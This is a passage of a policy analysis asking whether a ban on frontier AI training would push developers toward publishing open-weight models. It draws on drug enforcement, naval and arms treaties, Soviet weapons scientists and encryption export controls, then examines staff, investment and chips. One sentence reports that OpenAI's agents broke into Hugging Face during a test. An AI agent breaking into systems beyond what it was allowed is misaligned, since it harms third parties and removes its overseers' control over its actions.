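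When demand is steady, scarcity can raise sellers' revenue. Dell cites an estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the price of cocaine cuts the quantity people buy by only about 5 per cent. Sellers would then take in about 4.5 per cent more money, which can pay for new routes. People would presumably still want AI services after a training ban, too. But under most of the proposals firms could continue to serve their existing models, and the joint project might sell access to better ones. The unmet demand would be largest if the project kept its best models for governments.

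How hard it would be for a developer to switch to other work depends heavily on the compute threshold. Offenders who switch places or methods tend to choose ones close to those they already know. A smaller general-purpose model is very close to what a frontier developer already makes, and needs much the same engineers, software and chips. A large developer would hardly need to switch under Forethought's high limit, but under MAGIC's much lower one, new work would be a poorer replacement for the old. Publishing a finished model would be easy under either limit.

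Barred firms would also remain in business, at least at first, whereas police remove traffickers by arresting them, and even then others take their place. A barred firm's losses would depend on how many of its staff the joint project hired and whether its investors stayed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals to look for alternatives and opportunists to stop. By analogy, a company founded to build general-purpose models might continue the work when a conglomerate with other profitable businesses would drop it. If one firm gave up, another could still enter the market below the limit, as rival gangs did in Mexico.

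Barred firms fit the pattern least well in how close the substitute is. People who commit crimes for money look for other crimes that pay similarly. For a company that sells hosted access to its models, the most similar legal business is selling the same customers hosted access to a smaller model, charged the same way. Open release is a close substitute mainly for a company that already publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does. But that company would probably have published its next model even without a ban, so the release would add little or no displacement.

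### Where firms differ from traffickers

Traffickers who change routes and farmers who start growing coca are paid for their product, whereas a firm that publishes a model's weights gives them away. If a ban made good models scarce, people might value a new open model more, but they would not pay the developer more to download it. The price rise that drew Colombian farmers into coca therefore has no direct equivalent for open models. Demand could draw firms into open release only if they earned some indirect return, such as revenue from a related service.

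A large training cluster is also harder to hide than a coca field or a smuggling route, because it needs thousands of scarce chips in buildings with a large supply of electricity. This should make illegal frontier training difficult to continue, unless developers learn to train across many scattered sites. Easy detection would not prevent open releases where they are legal, since they need no secrecy there. A well-enforced ban could make such releases more likely by closing off the illegal alternatives.

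Legality also affects diffusion of benefits. Crime falls near a targeted area partly because offenders are unsure how far the extra enforcement reaches. A company's lawyers can read in the treaty that publishing weights is allowed, so this deterrent would be weaker unless the firm expected governments to extend the rules. Diffusion could still occur if the ban caused investors to leave or left outsiders with fewer strong models to distill from, because firms might then put less into open models than they would have without the ban.

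### Measuring displacement against a trend

Windle and Farrell dispute the common view that the global drug trade's growth over decades, despite heavy spending on enforcement, proves the balloon effect. They argue that growing international trade, better farming methods and looser border checks would have enlarged the drug trade anyway, and that enforcement probably contained it. They admit that testing this properly would require knowing how large the trade would be without enforcement, which nobody can know. Their optimism also rests mostly on studies of other crimes, and they say that much research on the drug industry remains to be done.

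Dandurand (2021) is much less hopeful in *Law Enforcement Strategies to Disrupt Illicit Drug Markets*, a review of the research which concludes that none of the strategies seems to have a lasting effect on drug markets. This would be a serious failure of enforcement, but not necessarily displacement, because a market can recover on the same street with the same dealers once the police leave.

It would be hard to tell how much a training ban contributed to progress in open models, because they would probably keep improving without one. The drug and crime studies give reason to expect some displacement, usually less than the activity a restriction removes, but they cannot show how much to expect from AI developers. Estimating that would require a comparison similar to the one by Alpert and colleagues, using release records from before and after the ban for firms it constrained tightly and firms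 it barely affected. Open-weight releases would be far easier to count than drug shipments because they are public.

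## What arms treaties, weapons scientists and encryption controls show

A barred firm would look for work that the law still allows, unlike drug traffickers, who respond to enforcement by breaking the law in a new way. Navies also turned to what was still allowed in the 1920s, when a treaty limited their largest ships but left the next largest almost unrestricted. American software companies had to find legal work under export controls on encryption, and Soviet weapons scientists had to find whatever work they could when their state collapsed. Some of what followed each change would have happened anyway, so estimating its effect requires knowing what people were already doing when it began.

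### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were each planning fleets of new battleships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers, the two largest types of gun-armed warship. A new battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and could replace only a ship at least 20 years old. Cruisers, the next type down, were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it liked.

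Navies built cruisers up to that limit, and it became the normal size. Britain and Australia acquired thirteen County-class cruisers, each of about 10,000 tons with eight 8-inch guns. The United States began with two Pensacola-class ships, and the other signatories built similar vessels. Firms subject to a compute threshold would have a similar reason to train models up to it.

Large cruisers predated the treaty, however. Britain had designed the Hawkins class, of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, during the war, and the negotiators set the cruiser limit high enough for Britain to keep these ships. Britain also needed cruisers to guard its trade routes, and the United States had few modern ones, so both would probably have built some without the treaty. But once navies could not spend on battleships, they had a strong reason to buy the most powerful ship still allowed. The treaty probably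 increased the number and size of new cruisers, though nobody can say by how much.

The new cruisers were also much smaller than the ships they replaced in naval budgets. All thirteen County-class ships together displaced about 130,000 tons, less than four battleships of the treaty's maximum size. Japan alone gave up three battlecruisers of about 41,000 tons each. It completed a fourth ship of the same class as an aircraft carrier, and the United States did the same with two unfinished battlecruisers. These conversions resemble a barred firm publishing a model it trained before the ban, because the navies found a legal use for something they had already paid for. The negotiators had expected conversions and wrote rules for them into the treaty.

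Closing the gap took eight years. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruisers in 1927, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total cruiser tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan, with a separate limit for ships with 8-inch guns. Japan and the United States then built large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches, which did not count towards the limit for 8-inch ships. Japan also built torpedo boats small enough to be exempt, and one capsized in 1934 because it was overloaded with weapons. These workarounds were minor compared with the cruiser building of the 1920s, because total cruiser tonnage was now capped too. The system ended in 1936, after Japan decided to leave.

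Eight years would be a very long time in AI. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for eight years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 6,500.

### Missile launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements (SALT I) in May 1972. One of them froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both countries then fitted missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers. By 1975, 550 of them held the Minuteman III missile, which carried three warheads, and the rest held missiles with one. The same launchers could therefore deliver 2,154 warheads instead of 1,054.

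This is not a clear case of displacement, because the freeze mainly failed to stop a change that was already under way. It may have made extra warheads more attractive, since neither side could add launchers. But the United States first tested the Minuteman III in 1968 and began deploying it in 1970, two years before the agreement. The Soviet Union deployed its first missiles of this kind in the mid-1970s but had started developing them before 1972. American planners wanted multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. On the same day as the freeze, the two governments signed a treaty that severely restricted such defences, which removed much of this reason, but deployment continued.

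A compute threshold has the same weakness as a cap on launchers. Developers can get more out of each unit of compute, and they were doing so every year before anyone proposed a ban.

Governments took much longer to deal with warheads than with cruisers. In 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed in Vladivostok that each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. A treaty with similar limits followed in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. Neither country could see how many warheads the other's missiles held, so the treaty's negotiators agreed to count every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as a multiple-warhead missile. In 1993 the American and Russian presidents signed START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on long-range land-based missiles. Russia withdrew in 2002, before the two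 countries had carried out the ban.

### A cheaper kind of weapon

Cruisers could replace battleships in some roles, and a second warhead serves the same purpose as a second missile. The displacement argument involves a bigger change, because firms would move from developing the most advanced system to giving away a lesser one. Weapons policy has a well-known theory of this kind. From the 1980s, American officials publicly called chemical and biological weapons a "poor man's atomic bomb", meaning that poorer countries would turn to them because nuclear weapons were too expensive or difficult.

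Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested whether countries treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as substitutes or acquire them together. They recorded which countries pursued or possessed each kind in every year from 1945 to 2000, including 33 that pursued chemical weapons and 16 that pursued biological ones. They then used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country that has not yet started a programme will do so in a given year. The results are ratios, where 1 means that a factor makes no difference and 8 means that it makes a new programme eight times as likely.

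Horowitz and Narang found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were about eight times as likely as others to start pursuing chemical weapons. The ratio fell to about five when they controlled for income, alliances, treaty membership, borders and domestic unrest, though it remained statistically significant. But countries that already had nuclear weapons almost never started a chemical or biological programme. Horowitz and Narang concluded that countries seek the weapons together at first, and lose interest in chemical and biological ones once they have a nuclear bomb.

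Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb and the Politics of Proliferation*, found serious problems with this result. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every country that acquired nuclear weapons already had chemical weapons. These countries could not start a programme they already had, so the model could not be used to test whether getting the bomb reduced their interest in chemical weapons. Many kept their chemical weapons for years after getting the bomb. The data also exist in three conflicting versions, and the one behind the published statistics omits programmes in seven countries.

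Poor Toulabi compiled a new dataset, traced allegations back to their original sources, and found far fewer programmes. With this data, possessing nuclear weapons no longer had a significant effect on whether a country started a chemical or biological programme. In the simplest model, countries pursuing nuclear weapons were still 2.6 times as likely to start pursuing biological ones, but this effect was not significant once the controls were included. Any such estimate is fragile because there are so few cases. In Horowitz and Narang's data, only five countries ever pursued nuclear and biological weapons at the same time.

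Neither analysis directly tests whether banning one weapon pushes countries towards another. That would require checking whether countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty became more likely to seek chemical or biological ones, but both analyses use membership of that treaty only to explain nuclear programmes. In the newer data, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were about 90 per cent less likely than other countries to start a chemical programme, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention were about 80 per cent less likely to start a biological one. A treaty against the supposed substitute may therefore help, although countries that don't want a weapon are also more willing to sign a treaty against it.

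Officials overlooked that countries want these weapons for different purposes. Poor Toulabi notes that South Africa and Rhodesia had small chemical and biological programmes for assassinating people and fighting insurgents, and that a nuclear bomb would not have helped with either. Similarly, open-weight release replaces frontier training only for a firm that can get some of the same benefits from it.

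### Scientists who lost their employer

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay. The state could no longer afford their work, though no treaty had barred them from it. Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea, so the United States and its partners set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, with a sister centre in Kyiv, to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research. The centres were still part of American policy when the Congressional Research Service (2009) described their grants alongside programmes to dismantle the weapons.

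Most of the displaced experts did not do what governments feared. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. In *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), a Pentagon adviser said that about 300 former employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want biological weapons.

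A few cases were more worrying. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, wrote in a memoir that he was desperate for work in 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discusses Vyacheslav Danilenko, who worked for three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute and later came under suspicion of helping Iran. He denied this and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

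Even a few scientists matter here because knowledge can be copied. A National Academies Press volume on the Moscow centre uses the example of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, to show that one or two people could do serious damage. Scientists could also pass on knowledge without moving abroad. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration towards training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed one such course, for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

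Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes to measure whether Western grants made them less willing to work in rogue states. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied and failed, and 38 per cent had never applied. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. In a lecture on the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball reported that the share was 12 per cent among scientists with Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest. According to the abstract of a conference paper with the same title, grants from Russian sources did not reduce willingness to work in those countries.

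These results suggest that the grants worked but do not prove it. The centre did not hand out grants at random, and scientists who applied to Western funders may already have been less interested in moving to North Korea. The finding on Russian grants makes it less likely that any successful researcher would have given the same answers, but it does not rule out this prior difference. The survey also measured what people said they would consider, and most people who consider moving never go. The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out some of the most important experts. The survey's funding came from the State Department programme it was meant to assess.

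Still, many experts left their field when the funding stopped, so a barred firm's frontier-training staff would not necessarily all move to open-weight models. But the survey also found that scientists who had done weapons work were neither more nor less willing to leave than other scientists, which suggests that their past work mattered less than other circumstances. Unlike a Russian physicist in 1992, an AI engineer would probably have several well-paid offers, and could work on open models without emigrating, breaking a law or dealing with a hostile government.

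### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key's length doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit ones. Until 1996, the United States treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, and companies needed a licence to export them. The government then moved most of the controls to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could now export certain 56-bit products if they submitted a plan to develop versions with a recovery feature, which would let someone other than the user regain access to the data. Americans could use strong encryption within the United States throughout this period.

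The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says the US government wanted its encryption controls to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and give it some influence over the products that companies developed. The government did not expect to stop that spread forever, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read fewer foreign messages.

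Foreign companies supplied some of the encryption that American companies could not. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and on average the foreign products were about as good as the American ones. Some foreign sellers advertised that their buyers would avoid American red tape and weakened encryption.

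The best evidence that the controls caused some of this growth comes from the German company Brokat. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. Within about four years, it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. By then encryption brought in at most 10 per cent of its revenue, so the controls had helped a rival enter a much larger business than encryption.

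The total of 805 products is weaker evidence. Encryption was growing everywhere because the internet was, and Hoffman and colleagues did not systematically update their 1997 count of 963 American products, though they expected it had risen too. The survey therefore can't show whether foreign companies were gaining on American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets, but also that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their ordinary products.

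Most of this displacement was to foreign competitors, but one encryption developer gave his work away. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. He later said he published it that year because of a Senate bill that would have pressed manufacturers to let the government read encrypted messages. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years over the export of PGP and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed its code as a book, since the export rules did not cover printed books.

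Zimmermann's account is unusually direct support for premise 2, that a restriction leads developers to publish more. But he was one programmer with strong political views and no large investors to satisfy. He also acted on a proposal that never became law, which suggests that a ban on frontier training could prompt some releases while governments were still negotiating it.

Companies generally obeyed the rules. The restrictions on American participation in open-source encryption were complicated enough that Hecker (2000) wrote a guide to them for developers and businesses, *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*. Netscape removed the encryption from its browser before publishing the source code in 1998, and programmers outside the United States soon added their own. The rule against publication therefore reduced what American firms released but did not keep strong encryption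 out of the public versions of their software.

Published designs spread more easily than products. Hoffman and colleagues found at least 123 foreign products that used Triple DES, which applies an American government encryption standard three times. At least 36 used Blowfish, which the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier published in 1993. Foreign programmers needed only the description of a method to write their own version. Model weights are even easier to reuse, because people who download them don't have to rebuild anything.

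In September 1999 the American government announced that it would simplify its encryption export controls, and it issued new regulations in January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports on exports, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. George Washington University's project page for its 1999 survey, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, claims that the survey arguably contributed to changes in the controls. Several lawsuits had also argued that the controls violated free speech, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* discusses the resulting court rulings. A rule against publishing weights might face a similar challenge in the United States.

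The export controls on encryption did have some effect. Even the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), which favours free use of encryption, calls them the most powerful obstacle to its spread. They kept strong encryption out of many products that ordinary people used, although determined people could still find it. The government judged the controls by whether they caused delay, and by that standard they at least partly succeeded. But a similar result would do little to reduce misuse of AI, because the main danger there comes from a few determined people rather than the average user.

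### How closely each case fits a training ban

Encryption is the closest match because anyone could copy the substitute and companies could not recall it. The naval treaties are the next closest, because established organisations moved straight to the most capable product still permitted. Demand was steady and switching was easy, the same conditions that made displacement large in the drug studies. The SALT case is a good model for a compute threshold but a poor one for displacement, because multiple warheads predated the treaty. The remaining two cases each cover only part of the argument.

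| Case, closest first | Where it resembles a training ban | Where it differs | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption controls | Copyable software; a limit stated as a number; some free publication | One programmer can write an encryption tool, but a large model needs thousands of chips | Accept that published goods escape, and expect delay at best |
| Naval treaties | The same builders moved to the largest ship still allowed | Ships take years to build, and governments can count and scrap them | Extend the cap to the next product |
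| SALT I | A limit on quantity left performance free | The shift began before the agreement | Extend the cap to what each permitted unit can do |
| Soviet scientists | Specialists lost the employer who needed their skills | They faced poverty rather than a ban, and the feared buyers were foreign states | Employ the experts |
| Chemical and biological weapons | A cheaper product supposedly replaced a more powerful one | Neither analysis tests the effect of a prohibition | Extend the cap if substitution is real, which the data do not establish |

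Accepting a shift into an uncapped activity conflicts with extending the cap to that activity only if governments act late. Britain, the United States and Japan could leave cruisers uncapped for eight years and then limit them, because a navy can scrap surplus ships. A government that waited eight years to restrict open-weight releases could stop new ones, but the models already published would remain in use. A release rule modelled on the London treaty would therefore have to start no later than the training ban, and Zimmermann's example suggests that even this could be too late for some finished models.

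## Whether barred staff, money and chips would stay in model building

Premise 1 of the displacement argument is that barred firms would keep much of their staff, money and chips in model building, as navies that could no longer build battleships put their shipyards, crews and budgets into cruisers. But a firm has less control over its staff and money than over its chips. Engineers can resign and investors can refuse to fund anything new, while chips stay where they are until their owner finds a better use for them.

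### Where the staff could go

An engineer who trains frontier models at a barred firm would have six main options.

| Option | What might attract people | What might put them off | Would the work add to open models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joint project | The largest training runs; a public purpose | Secrecy, vetting, perhaps citizenship rules | Only if the project publishes weights |
| Smaller general-purpose models | The same skills and colleagues; shares in a start-up | Falling further behind the project | Yes, if the firm publishes them |
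| Products built on existing models | Paying customers; many employers | Less research | Rarely |
| Safety and security | Conviction; new demand from regulators | Fewer posts | No |
| Other fields, such as robotics or biology | New problems; no ceiling on narrow systems | Years of specialised experience lose value | No |
| Another country | Frontier training outside the treaty | Family, visas, scarce chips | Possibly |

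People who leave one frontier developer now mostly go to another. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the British company Zeki Data analysed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. A ban would end frontier training at all three companies unless the joint project hired them as contractors. If training there ended, the jobs most like the ones these people chose would be at the project itself.

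The project could hire many of them and still leave enough for the barred firms. If it hired 5,000 of the people in Zeki's sample, nearly 16,000 would remain. By comparison, DeepSeek's technical report on V3, one of the strongest open-weight models of its day, credits roughly 200 people.

Some researchers already leave frontier developers for companies that publish weights. Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in 2024 and now aim to build open models. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. According to Nolan, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, which publishes many of its models, gained most from this. Researchers also move back to frontier developers. Barret Zoph left OpenAI and joined Thinking Machines, the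 start-up of its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* mentions that he later returned to OpenAI. A lasting ban would make such a return less attractive.

### What decides between the options

Pay is the most obvious influence on staff, and much of it comes as shares. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a report that OpenAI offered retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and gave new employees full rights to their stock options sooner. A ban would weaken this incentive to stay at a barred firm. If the firm's share price depends on the hope that it will lead the field, its engineers would lose much of their future pay on the day the ban began, just as the joint project started recruiting.

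Even very large sums do not reliably keep people. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, and part of the team from his company, Character.ai. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that he would not match Meta's offers and that employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. The investment firm SignalFire found that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the people it hired over the previous two years, against 78 per cent at DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Belief in the company may explain part of this, but Anthropic was also growing fast and its shares were gaining value, so the figures cannot separate that belief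 from the hope of getting rich.

Access to computing power does not always keep researchers at a lab. People have left DeepMind even though it has Google's chips. Current and former employees told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. Jerry Tworek, who led the development of OpenAI's first reasoning model, gave a similar reason when he left in January 2026 to try research that was "hard to do at OpenAI" (TechBriefly, 2026).

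The joint project could offer researchers plenty of chips but little freedom, which would make recruiting harder. DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research in 2025, with a six-month embargo on some papers, and Zeki's researchers think it may have lost staff as a result. The joint project would be far stricter. Belfield notes that many secure government sites require employees to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country, and to ask permission before traveling to a scientific conference abroad. Researchers who cannot or will not meet those conditions would be natural recruits for outside firms.

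Contracts are a weaker barrier. Some AI companies use non-compete clauses, but California, where most of the large American developers are based, enforces almost none of them.

Many engineers could also leave model building easily. The Pragmatic Engineer lists the payments company Stripe and the data company Databricks among the main companies that both Anthropic and OpenAI recruit from. These recruits have worked on ordinary software and could return to it. DeepMind has been gaining specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science while losing specialists in language models. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reports another Zeki analysis, from 2025, which found that as many top AI workers left the United States as arrived. That suggests they are mobile, though few of them can have left because of a restriction on training.

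All these moves took place during a hiring boom. Research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23 per cent a year since 2022, and a ban would probably end that growth. With fewer offers from rival firms, more people might stay with their current employers, and more might have to leave the field.

### What staff did during the pauses of 2026

Two frontier developers stopped some of their own training in 2026, and both have described what their employees did instead.

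Anthropic moved first, in April, because it judged that its exposure to attackers was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it sent about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved to safeguards from pre-training and reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks). Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The 150 engineers had been building products, and managers moved them because security needed more staff, not because a training pause had left them idle.

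Anthropic took a second measure that April, which is more informative about training staff. For roughly a month, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models. The people responsible for the environments spent the time testing and repairing them, and the company found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

OpenAI's situation was closer to that of a barred firm. In July its agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face during a test, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller training runs and evaluations, and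 it put substantial engineering work into securing its research systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites one unnamed person as saying that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security that August.

OpenAI held back its largest run and turned to smaller ones, as premise 1 predicts. But it wanted the smaller runs to help it judge whether the large one was safe to start. A barred firm could not start the large run, so it would train smaller models only if they were worth having for their own sake.

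Not everyone at OpenAI shifted towards safety, either. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays a report that the company dissolved the team assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July, during this episode, and divided its duties among senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to concentrate on ChatGPT.

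These pauses are weak evidence about a lasting ban because the companies chose them, employees kept their pay and shares, and everyone expected the training to resume. Neither company's account mentions anyone moving to open-weight models, but a firm that plans to restart in two weeks has no reason to change its business. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. A permanent stop would please the same people, but it might lower morale overall by taking away the work that many of their colleagues joined to do.

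### Whether investors would keep paying

Investors put money into a frontier developer because they expect its future models to lead the market and earn far more than today's. The sums are large because costs have risen quickly. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a cluster costs about ten times as much as a training run on it, and that both costs rise about tenfold with each generation of models. By those estimates, a cluster for GPT-5-generation models would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and one for the next generation would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

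A ban would remove the reason for the most expensive of these investments, since nobody would pay for a $50 billion cluster to carry out an illegal training run. It would also relieve the firm of its largest future cost. A developer with many paying customers could then pay for a smaller model each year from its revenue, without raising money from investors. That could last until the joint project began selling something much better to the same customers. A young company that still loses money and depends on its next funding round would be in trouble much sooner. Meta and Google could pay for models out of advertising revenue for as long as their managers thought it worthwhile.

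Investors have also put large sums into companies that publish weights. Mistral announced €1.7 billion in new funding in September 2025, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Reflection AI announced $2 billion a month later, in a round led by Nvidia. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025 and released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026. Nvidia also develops open-weight models, called Nemotron, and can fund them from its chip business without outside investors.

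The three start-ups' 2025 funding rounds don't show that investors would pay as much for open models under a ban. All three raised their money when they could still hope to reach the frontier, and Reflection AI presented that as its aim. Thinking Machines had no model to sell, so its investors were mainly betting on its founders. Investors were similarly enthusiastic this year about David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first round, according to Nolan. If investors will pay that much for a famous researcher with or without open weights, the 2025 rounds are weak evidence of how much they value openness.

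Still, the sums are large compared with what a barred firm would need. At the prices and speeds that Scher and colleagues use, 16,000 H100 chips cost about $500 million and would take two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in the Intelsat-style plan. Spending $2 billion on chips alone would cut that to six months. Under MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, $5 million of chips could complete the largest legal run in 73 days. A ban could therefore drive away most of the investment in AI and still leave enough to train models up to a low limit.

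### What would happen to the clusters

Some barred firms would not own the chips they train on. Belfield observes that rising costs have pushed every frontier developer without its own giant data centres to partner with a cloud company that has them. If OpenAI or Anthropic no longer needed a cluster it rents, the cloud company would look for another customer, which could be the joint project, a bank or an open-weight start-up. Who used these chips next would depend as much on the cloud companies as on the barred firms.

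Serving existing models to customers would probably use most of a barred firm's computing capacity, because demand is strong. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and within three days it had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked chips. It planned to publish the weights, which would let other companies run the model on their own machines. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that this would in effect make available the computing capacity others had already built. A barred firm with idle chips could earn money by hosting an open model, which would help that model reach more people without making any model more capable.

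A company could use its chips mostly to serve customers and still train new models. The hypothetical company with 16,000 H100s needs 29 days, about 8 per cent of the year, to repeat its run of 4×10²⁵ FLOP, so it could train one new model of that size annually and use the cluster for customers the other 92 per cent of the time. It could not easily train a much larger model. A successor with ten times the compute would occupy the whole cluster for about 290 days, leaving no chips to serve customers during that time.

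The joint project might buy or rent some of these chips, but it would be more interested in newer ones. Belfield expects that by the time governments agreed on a project, other buyers would already have ordered the current generation, so the project would start with the next one. This would leave barred firms with roughly the chips they had when the ban began.

Control of new chips would then determine how far they could go. Belfield suggests that governments could refuse to let a company concentrate large numbers of advanced chips unless it submits to oversight. He also describes chips with a built-in limit on how fast they exchange data, which would stop a buyer from joining them into a large training cluster. Such chips could still serve many customers. Manufacturers would have to add the limit during production, so it would not affect clusters already in use.

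A firm with a fixed stock of chips would still be able to improve its models. If training methods kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then three years into the ban the firm's 29-day run would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 10²⁷ FLOP today. The firm would probably do worse than that, because developers find better methods partly by experimenting on ever larger clusters. In an essay published in September 2026, OpenAI attributes progress in AI, at a high level, to growing computing power. The joint project would have both the better methods and the new chips, so the gap between its models and the firm's should widen even as the firm's models improve.

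### Which resource would run short first

Skilled people are the most likely to stay in model building, because the work below the limit is close to what they do now and a strong team can be small. Money for very large projects is the most likely to leave. Most of the chips would stay with their current owners, who would use more of them to serve customers than to train models.

With a high limit such as 10²⁷ FLOP, chips are the main constraint on building a highly capable open model. There would be enough engineers outside the project, and $2 billion funding rounds would pay for a lot of training, but a firm that could not buy new chips would take most of a year to go even one step beyond its present scale. Restricting sales of new chips would therefore hold back open models more than hiring away another thousand engineers would.

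If training runs were limited to 10²⁴ FLOP, staff would matter most, because progress would depend on better methods. A large cluster would still help them try more ideas. In a year, 16,000 H100s could complete about 500 maximum-size runs, whereas a start-up with 160 could complete five. Under this kind of ban, the joint project would do more to make open models less capable by recruiting the researchers who are best at efficient training than by buying up old chips.

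## Why a firm that cannot lead might publish its weights

Barred firms would probably keep enough engineers and chips to go on building general-purpose models. Premise 2 is that they would publish the weights of more of those models than they would have without the ban. A firm makes that choice after it has paid for the training, so it only has to compare what it could still earn from a closed model with what it would gain from an open one.

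In March 2024 Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, said that a company with a leading model would very likely be irrational to publish it, but that a laggard might publish its model because it has no value if kept closed. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) reports that Moonshot kept its own models closed at the time and had begun to publish them by August 2025. A ban on frontier training might put today's leading developers in the laggards' position, since they could no longer train the best model.

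### What a firm can gain by giving a model away

Economists who study open-source software usually explain free releases by what else the company sells. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, credits this explanation to Lerner and Tirole (2002), among others. A free program attracts users to a paid product that goes with it, called a complement. Publishing pays if the extra profit on the complement exceeds the lost profit on the program. If a release would add $50 million a year to a company's cloud sales, the company can easily give away a model that earns $10 million, but not one that earns $1 billion.

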